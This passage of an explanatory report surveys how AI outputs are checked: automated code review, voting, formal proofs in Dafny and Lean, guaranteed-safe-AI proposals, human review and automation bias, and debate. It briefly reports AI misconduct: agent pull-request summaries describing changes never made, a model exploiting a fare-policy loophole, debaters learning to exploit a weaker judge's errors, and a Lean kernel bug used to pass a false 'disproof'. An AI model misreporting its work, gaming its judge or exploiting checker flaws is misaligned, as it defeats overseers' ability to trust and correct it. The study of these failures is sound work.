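OpenAI's reviewer shows how the right balance between errors depends on who uses the verifier. It can search the whole codebase and run programs, which Trębacz and colleagues found let it catch more serious bugs with fewer false alarms than reading only the changed lines. They chose to let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth making when this quantity is positive:

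P × (cost saved) − (cost of checking the comment) − (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose checking a reviewer's comment takes a programmer 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If the bug would take an hour to fix later, the reviewer should report it whenever the comment has more than a 21% chance of being correct. For a bug that would take only 10 minutes to fix later, the chance has to be above 75%.

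The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. An author's response is only a rough sign that a comment was right, and these figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed.

A reviewer tuned for few false alarms is a poor choice for approving code automatically, because any mistake it misses is then accepted. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. When they use automated checks to train models, they instead try to catch as many mistakes as possible, since no programmer has to read the false alarms. An airline that lets an AI agent issue refunds without human review should also have its automated checks reject refunds when in doubt.

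### Checking steps or only the result

A check on the final result measures what matters most, but it may come too late to stop an action such as paying a refund. Checking each step can stop the action in time, but it also raises more alarms about errors that would have done no harm. *MASIF* (2026) studied mistakes that groups of agents made without spoiling the final result. In a fifth of these cases, the agent that made the mistake soon noticed and repaired it.

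However, fixing an error doesn't always lead to a correct result. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) looked at tasks in which agents made at least one error while building financial models. MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of such tasks but completed only 9% correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one in a similar share, 50%, but completed 45% correctly, so repair rates alone would not show how much the two models differed.

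What a step check examines matters as much as when it runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the mistake before the failure, and that in 88% of those runs no agent used it. In 44 runs a verifier approved faulty work. Some of these verifiers should have checked the source of a supposed fact, others the actual state of the system, and others whether the agent was doing the task the user had asked for. Before a cancellation, an airline's verifier should therefore reread the booking, the policy and the customer's request instead of relying on the agent's notes.

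### A million steps without an error

If an agent can check every step well enough, errors no longer accumulate over a long task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that got 99.9% of moves right would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

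The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and treated every move as a separate task:

1. The software gives the model the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model returns the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards any response that is in the wrong format or reaches a limit of 750 tokens.
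4. It collects further responses until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, and then uses that answer as the starting point for the next move.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to a single alternative. The chance that the right answer is the first to lead by k votes is:

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect run.

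| Lead required | 99% of votes right | 99.9% of votes right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | about 0% | about 0% |
| 2 votes | about 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | over 99.99% |

At these success rates, reaching a three-vote lead takes little more than three responses per move. The required lead grows logarithmically with the number of moves, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes. In the actual run, the system made every move correctly.

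The calculation assumes that a wrong vote on a move doesn't make another one more likely. This was nearly true. When the researchers ran 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, the model got none of them wrong both times. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding long or badly formatted responses removed many of these cases. One move still took 18 votes. In a sample of the wrong responses to it, the model had read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one.

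Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is the most likely one. If 40% of votes are right and 60% are for the same wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it 2% of the time. A single move where a wrong answer was the most likely one would probably have ruined the run.

Several features of the puzzle made success possible. The prompt contained a strategy that always works, so the model only had to apply it. The full position fits in a few lines, so each call could start without a long history. Each move has exactly one right answer, and software can count votes by looking for exact matches before any move takes effect. The moves are about equally difficult, and the researchers knew the right answers in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and calculate the vote lead they needed.

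An airline request lacks most of these features. Nobody knows the sequence of steps beforehand, and the customer may change the request halfway through. Two good replies can differ in every sentence, so the software can't count votes by exact matching. If the policy is ambiguous, most attempts may misread it in the same way. Voting on larger pieces of work avoids having to define every small step, but the cost of running the model then rises exponentially with the size of each piece, because independent attempts rarely match in every detail.

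Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short conventional program could solve the puzzle, and they leave open how many important tasks can be split up this way. In an early experiment with multiplication, they also had the model divide the problem into parts and vote on the division. The system correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers. But multiplication has a single right answer that is easy to compare, so the experiment doesn't show whether voting would work for a task such as handling a complaint.

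## When can an output be proved correct?

Tests, model judges and majority votes can all accept a wrong output. Formal verification avoids this when people can state in mathematical terms what a correct output must satisfy. A person or a model then writes a proof, in a formal language with fixed rules, that the output meets this specification. A small program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules. One rule, for example, allows the step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B".

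The author of the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker examines every step. If the false acceptance rate in the earlier formula for accepted results is zero, every accepted result is right, however weak the agent is. An agent may find a valid proof only once in a thousand attempts, but the checker rejects all the failures.

### A sorting function that returns nothing

A proof covers only what its specification requires. Suppose an airline wants a function that sorts a list of refunds from smallest to largest. In Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification, a careless version might look like this:

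```
method Sort(refunds: seq<int>) returns (sorted: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |sorted| ==> sorted[i] <= sorted[j]
{
  sorted := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification, which requires that no item in the result be larger than a later one. The line in braces is the program, which returns an empty list for any input. An empty list has no items in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the program.

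Some obvious repairs still allow wrong results:

| Specification | A result for 30, 10, 30 that meets it |
|---|---|
| In order | an empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same values as the input | 10, 30 |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | 10, 30, 30 |

Stating the full requirement takes one more line, `ensures multiset(sorted) == multiset(refunds)`, which requires each value to occur as often in `sorted` as in `refunds`. A function could still meet this specification and be too slow to use, because the specification doesn't limit running time.

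An ordinary test on 30, 10, 30 would have exposed the empty-list program. Tests are only partial specifications, but they are an easy way to find out whether a formal specification is incomplete.

### Mathematics proved by AI

The best evidence for machine-checked AI work comes from mathematics. Most of this work uses Lean, a proof assistant, which is software for writing and checking formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, took people about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days.

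Those projects formalised proofs that mathematicians already had. In November 2026, an OpenAI model settled an open question, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. It concerns polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces and straight edges in any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the largest number of edges on the shortest route between any two corners. Hirsch originally asked whether the diameter can ever exceed the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six faces, three dimensions and a diameter of 3, so it equals this limit. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polytope that exceeds the limit by about 5%.

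Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the two numbers is always an upper limit. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) describes years of attempts to settle this, including an online collaboration Kalai ran in 2010. OpenAI's model proved that no such polynomial exists. Nobody could confirm this by measuring an example. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) repeats an AI system's estimate that the smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a number with ten quintillion digits. Huiberts, who works on optimisation, had not read the proof but believed the result because it came with a Lean certificate.

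Such a certificate proves that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and definitions. People still have to confirm that "polytope", "face" and "diameter" have their usual meanings in the code, and that the formal statement contradicts the conjecture. These checks take far less work than following the proof, but Huiberts's confidence depends on somebody having done them.

The certificate may also cover less than the papers published with it. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof that disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without any kinks. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the formal theorem is only the negation of the conjecture. One counterexample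 is enough to prove that negation. A public build report shows that Lean accepted the proof with only its standard axioms and no gaps.

The papers also argue that infinitely many such exotic spheres exist, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover. The main paper uses a different method from the Lean proof to distinguish its spheres from the ordinary one. The Lean proof therefore settles the conjecture but doesn't check the main paper's argument. Specialists have begun to examine the papers.

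A similar mismatch caused a dispute over OpenAI's September 2026 proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. Scientific American reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, answer that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so it gives no assurance about the written argument. Both points can hold. If the formal theorem correctly states the intended result, Lean's acceptance proves that result even if the written proof contains a mistake. But the written argument matters as much as the result to someone who wants to learn the method or reuse it elsewhere.

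### Programs with proofs

A proof about a program can cover every input, including inputs nobody thought to test. Suppose a loop adds up a list of refunds. The proof uses a loop invariant, a property that holds before and after every pass through the loop. Here, the invariant is that the running total equals the sum of the refunds processed so far. It holds at the start, when both are zero, and adding the next refund preserves it. So when the loop reaches the end of the list, the total is the sum of all the refunds, however many there are.

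Dafny and Verus (for Rust programs) translate such properties into logical formulas and pass them to an automatic solver. The solver often fails without hints such as loop invariants. DafnyBench, a set of 782 programs with specifications, tests whether a model can supply the missing hints. Claude 3 Opus solved 68% when the benchmark came out. A year later, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reported 96%, but according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), that figure counts every program solved by at least one of several models. The best single model reached about 89%. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) reached 92.7% with an agent that repairs its work each time the verifier rejects it.

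Supplying hints for an existing program is easier than writing the program and its proof together. Bursuc and colleagues tested the harder task, which they call vericoding, by giving models only a formal specification.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The three sets contain different numbers and mixes of problems, so the rates aren't a direct ranking of the languages. Adding an English description made no significant difference, which suggests that the formal specification contained all the models needed. In real work, someone has to write that specification first. *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of 189 programming tasks, therefore covers writing the specification as well as the code and the proof.

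Comparable figures for 2026 are scarce. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that no benchmark for Lean or Verus has become standard. Breen and colleagues introduced 250 competition-style problems in Dafny, on which their agent did substantially better than GPT-5.5 alone. They also found that verification and runtime tests measure different things, so a developer needs both.

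Large projects give a better idea of what AI can currently do. Early in 2026, a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input, according to the talk *Lean* (2026) by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. He said nobody had expected this to be possible yet.

Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, went on to a much larger target, the program that runs almost all Python code. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 5.5, work through it one function at a time:

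1. An agent copies a function from the original C code into Lean, line by line.
2. Software compares the copy with real Python on tens of thousands of inputs.
3. The agent proves properties of the copy, and Lean checks the proofs.
4. A second agent, which didn't write the work, reviews it and can refuse to accept it.

By November the reviewing agents had accepted 4,071 functions, and the project had covered about 16% of the code. It had also produced 418 bug reports, including about 55 for faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

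These proofs apply to the Lean copies. Only testing connects the copies to the C code, so a difference that no test input triggers would go unnoticed. The proofs also depend on conditions that other code has to ensure. For example, the proofs about the function that counts the numbers in a range assume that the step size isn't zero. Even for a program written directly in Lean, the compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions, could introduce an error. Anyone who extends a proof to the running program also has to trust the compiler, as ammkrn, a developer of proof-checking software, points out.

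### Mistakes in the formal statement

Someone who wants to rely on a machine-checked proof has to read its statement closely. The post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. But zero is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

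That mistake would do little harm, because Lean would reject every attempted proof. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is much more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately put one into a statement of the Goldbach conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring two primes to add up to the target, the altered statement required their sum minus the target to equal 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore pass for a target of 20, because 6 − 20 is 0. Six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof, since the altered statement is true.

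Three lines are easy to inspect, but some statements depend on thousands of lines. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Buzzard counted about 5,600 lines of definitions that a reader would have to check to be sure what the formal proof establishes, and had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate ones. Buzzard thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the statement false, but weaker evidence against mistakes like the one in Karazoupis's example.

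The simplest problem is that a proof may establish something other than the paper's main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 had Lean code by Buzzard's count. For about 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

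A publisher that checks its own work can still overstate what it has proved. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of the site's 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, so software can't be guaranteed to make this comparison correctly in every case. This also means that a second AI model's approval of a translation is a judgement, with an error rate, as with any model used as a judge. A mathematician can still compare one short statement with its formal version, because the proof concerns the worst case.

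### Bugs in the checker

The checker is also software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean and nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof. But it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. Another programmer used the same bug to prove a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the kernel could have accepted any statement.

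de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) reports that the developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. Nanoda had accepted the proof because of a different bug, which its developers had already fixed, but Kumar had used a week-old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questions whether second checkers are worthwhile. Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main checker missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model had found several more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda had caught all of them. A second checker therefore adds protection, but as with pairs of model judges, an invalid proof can still get through if both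 checkers have flaws that allow it.

Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude models wrote the proof under close human supervision. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), the official Lean kernel checked the proof, which assumes standard set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler could still affect con-leche, so the developers also made a Rust version, which depends on a different compiler. Dafny has no comparable small kernel, so its users have to trust the translation into formulas and the automatic solver.

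Most users need to rule out only problems simpler than an attack on the kernel. Lean's documentation recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be deceptive, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Double tick in the editor | Confirms that the proof of the theorem itself is complete |
| List of axioms | Reveals gaps in earlier results and assumptions that the author added |
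| Replay of the stored proof | Detects theorems that bypassed the checker |
| Comparator | Builds the proof in isolation and compares its statement with a trusted copy |

The comparator suits AI-written proofs best, because a person writes the statement separately and the AI can't alter it. But the comparator can't check whether that person wrote the right statement.

### Outcomes outside the computer

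An airline could use formal verification for part of its agent's work. Under the policy described earlier, a cancellation is allowed if:

W or F or B or (I and R)

Here W means that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, F that the airline cancelled the flight, B that the ticket is in business class, I that the customer has travel insurance, and R that the insurance covers the reason. Engineers could prove that the cancellation tool rejects every request that doesn't meet this condition, whatever the language model outputs. The proof would cover only the tool's ordinary code, so they wouldn't have to prove anything about the model.

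The software can look up W, F, B and I in the database, but R requires judgment. If a customer writes that a daughter has a fever, someone has to decide whether the insurance covers a child's illness and whether the story is true. The proof can guarantee that the tool never cancels an insured economy ticket on this ground unless the record shows a covered reason, but not that the record is right.

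Proving that an output follows the policy also leaves open any loophole in the policy, like the one Claude Opus 4.5 used to change a basic economy flight. For other parts of the job, such as writing a clear and considerate reply to a complaint, nobody knows how to write a full specification.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, so the world model doesn't have to predict everything exactly.

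The argument for this approach is that a powerful system may face situations that no test included, while a proof covers every situation the world model allows. People also wouldn't have to understand or trust the system, because a checker would examine its proof. The argument looks stronger now than it did in 2024, when writing the proofs seemed likely to take an enormous amount of expert work. AI has since written proofs of millions of lines in days.

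Cheaper proofs do little for the other two components. Suppose a proof limits the chance of serious harm to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something that matters. The chance of harm is then at most:

0.01 + 0.000001

Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from uncertainty about the model, so making the proof a thousand times stronger would hardly change the total. Experiments and monitoring can reduce that uncertainty, but they bring back the reliance on evidence that the proof was meant to avoid.

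The safety specification has the same weakness as the sorting function's, with much worse consequences. A rule that prohibits physical injury would allow a system to ruin someone financially. A system that searches hard for ways to reach its goal may find omissions people missed, as happened with the Collatz "disproof" in Lean's kernel.

Supporters can reasonably reply that an imperfect model is better than none, because it makes assumptions explicit and lets critics challenge them one at a time. They can also begin with narrow uses, such as proving that a medical pump never exceeds a set dose. This requires a model of the pump and its sensors, which engineers can test thoroughly. Proving that a general assistant never causes serious harm would require a model of everyone who might act on its answers.

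## What do human reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

Much of an AI agent's work has no full specification, so a person is usually the last check on it. Like software tests and model judges, human reviewers accept some wrong outputs. They also cost more than software and have limited time.

### Ten times the output

Suppose an airline's staff can spend 50 hours a day reviewing an AI agent's results. Each result takes three minutes to review, so they can check 1,000 a day. The agent gets 10% of its results wrong, and the reviewers accept 20% of the wrong results they see. The table shows what happens as the agent produces more results while the review hours stay the same.

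| Results per day | Share examined | Wrong results produced | Wrong results that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 200 | 120 |
| 5,000 | 20% | 500 | 420 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 920 |

Output grows tenfold, but the number of wrong results that take effect grows 46-fold because reviewers no longer check most of them. To bring that number back down to 20 a day, the agent would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

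The airline could instead have staff look at all 10,000 results for 18 seconds each. A person would then have approved every result, but the reviewers would probably miss far more errors. A court in Los Angeles is an example of how little a hurried review can catch. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment. Court staff have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements, in files that average 55 pages.

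Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, examined 92 requests for default judgments. Six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had granted all six. Law students with a checklist and up to ten minutes per case rejected cases with such defects 8 times out of 11, but they also wrongly rejected 18% of the cases without such a defect.

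A reviewer who rejected everything would catch every mistake but also reject all the correct output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends testing both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error this bias causes: following wrong advice, and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it.

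Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers. About a third of them worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be correct on some problems and confidently wrong on others. They consulted it on about half of the problems, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. At those rates, if a chatbot is right half the time, only 54% of the answers people accept from it are right, so their review adds almost nothing.

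People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right but only 31.5% when it was wrong, and they were more confident in their answers than people who worked alone. In a later experiment, immediate feedback and a small payment for each correct answer raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%. Few reviewers at work get immediate feedback, however. The rates may also be worse than in ordinary work because the problems were designed to mislead, and the people who chose to consult the chatbot may have been the least sure of the answer.

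Training and expertise don't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three patients. These doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three cases with altered advice, accuracy on those was nearly 29 percentage points lower.

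*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment with mammograms that found even larger effects. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of images correctly, but only 45.5% when a supposed AI system suggested the wrong category. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The system's first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Reviewers have the same reason to trust an agent that is usually right.

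### Review of AI-written code

Programmers propose changes to a project through pull requests, which others can review before the project accepts them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, studied 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. They found no recorded review for 61%. AI tools alone reviewed another 23%, and a person helped review the remaining 16%.

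People may be no more likely to neglect AI-written code than human-written code. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's. But 26% of human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with 2% on people's requests. The remaining comments include remarks as brief as "thanks", so the data don't measure how closely anyone read the code. The data also exclude any checks that programmers made before submitting their agents' work.

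People take longer to review AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code. Reviewers can't safely save time by reading only the agent's summary. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that 1.7% of agent-written pull requests had descriptions that were seriously inconsistent with the code, and some described changes the agent had never made.

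None of these studies measured the share of bugs that human reviewers miss. Indirect evidence, such as how often OpenAI's researchers had to step in on their agents' longer tasks, suggests that human attention is still needed.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review a computer system it used to enforce welfare rules. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the next month a journalist told the department that an academic had found references in it to works that didn't exist. According to letters the department later released, these included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, which the report cited on six pages. Fortune (2025) names the academic as Chris Rudge of Sydney University and adds that the report contained an invented quotation from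 a court judgment.

Deloitte acknowledged that it had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that Deloitte had not disclosed this when the errors came to light. It demanded repayment of the final instalment of 97,587 Australian dollars, and Deloitte agreed to a partial refund. Deloitte corrected the references and the case summary but maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected.

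A one-minute library search was enough to catch the invented books, and it took no special expertise. The report went through both Deloitte and a government department, and each may have assumed the other had checked the references. Checking a real reference takes longer, because someone has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim. The corrections also don't establish whether Deloitte's findings were right, which depends on its analysis of the system.

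### Evidence that a reviewer can check

Citations can make review faster and more accurate if they take the reviewer straight to the evidence. Worledge and colleagues built an AI assistant for the court that gives a recommendation on each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the case file. Before the language model writes its explanation, ordinary software confirms that each quotation appears in the file, which rules out invented quotations like the one in Deloitte's report.

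In a trial with 66 law students, those who used an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on each requirement and took 26% less time than those without it. They found 17 of 18 errors in the amounts requested, compared with 11 of 18 for students without the assistant. The improvement was largest where students otherwise had to search many pages for a date, a balance or an address. Students accepted some of the assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them.

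Explanations without checkable evidence are less dependable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites a study in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easier than doing the task.

The format of a model's advice also affects how often reviewers catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, most of them with advice from GPT-4. When the model's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possibilities gave that diagnosis 63–80% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw step-by-step reasoning and 25–31% for those who saw a diagnosis with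 little or no explanation.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, 12 points ahead of those without AI. Part of this advantage came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it gave its reasoning and 75% when it gave a plain answer. The reasoning didn't make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses.

### Where to look first

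Reviewers with limited time can catch more errors if they know which outputs are doubtful. In the airline example, staff have time to examine 1,000 of the 10,000 results each day. If a confidence score puts half of the errors into that tenth, staff stop 400 wrong results instead of 80, while the other 600 still take effect.

Warnings can also help people who look at every case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors advice from ChatGPT-5.1 with planted errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others. The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues, and the traffic light will be green when all three models share the error.

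Another remedy is to have reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but reviewers have to redo the task themselves, so the method suits a few high-stakes cases better than thousands of routine ones.

### Critiques written by models

A model can also save reviewers time by writing a critique that points to possible mistakes, but reviewers who read the same critique no longer give independent opinions. In a very small test, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four people an AI-written critique of a research paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The closer agreement might mean that the critique was accurate, or only that all four relied on it. One of them went back to the paper and warned that the critique might be biased.

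### Debate

Debate is a proposed method for checking outputs that a reviewer can't judge alone. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a less knowledgeable judge chooses between them. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend, so the judge only has to follow the exchange rather than work out the answer independently.

Earlier studies of debate had mixed results, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but otherwise it didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. In one experiment that used a weaker model's verdicts as rewards, the debaters became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit that model's mistakes.

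Carro and colleagues tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two claims, and people without expertise chose an answer before and after reading the exchange. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single model that argued for one claim, which was equally likely to be true or false. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

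The improvement looks larger than it is because the debate group started well below 50%, the score expected from guessing. It started that low partly because the researchers had recruited about equal numbers of people with true and false beliefs about each topic. Comparing the final scores is fairer: 57.6% for the debate group and 48.8% for the other group. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. People still chose the wrong claim 42% of the time after a debate.

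Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the question did not improve accuracy. Across the single-judge and discussion groups, judgments with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments met that cutoff.

Weaker models were unreliable replacements for the human judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company would have to test its own judge on questions with known answers before relying on debate.

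### Correct but poorly understood

Even a perfect check of correctness doesn't show that anyone understands the result. Huiberts accepted the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture because of its Lean certificate. To understand it, a mathematician would also need to know why the construction works, which assumptions it needs and where else the idea might apply.

This distinction has become a practical problem in theoretical computer science. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026) says that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major conferences, is becoming more common. The program committee of STOC, one of those conferences, says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

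The committee responded with experimental rules for the 2027 conference. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public, carry the authors' names, and must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The limit on submissions protects reviewers' time. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has a similar limit for 2027 of 20 papers per author, or one for authors who have never published at a major conference in the field. But a limit per author doesn't cap the total number of submissions. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as either of the two previous conferences received. With the same number of reviewers, each paper would get about half as much attention.

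The video is meant to show that the author understands the work, which neither a proof checker nor a correct answer can establish. It is a weak test, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI wrote, and viewers can't ask questions. Live questions are harder to prepare for. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), Lance Fortnow discusses advice from a group of theory faculty, who urge hiring committees to test how well candidates understand their work and to consider at most three of their works from July 2026 onward.

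How well people need to understand a result depends on what they will do with it. An airline can use a cancellation tool with a machine-checked proof even if none of its staff can follow the proof. But when a passenger finds a loophole in the fare rules, someone has to understand those rules well enough to rewrite the specification.

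## How are actions checked and limited while a system runs?

The software that carries out an agent's tool calls can also check each call first and reject it before it has any effect.

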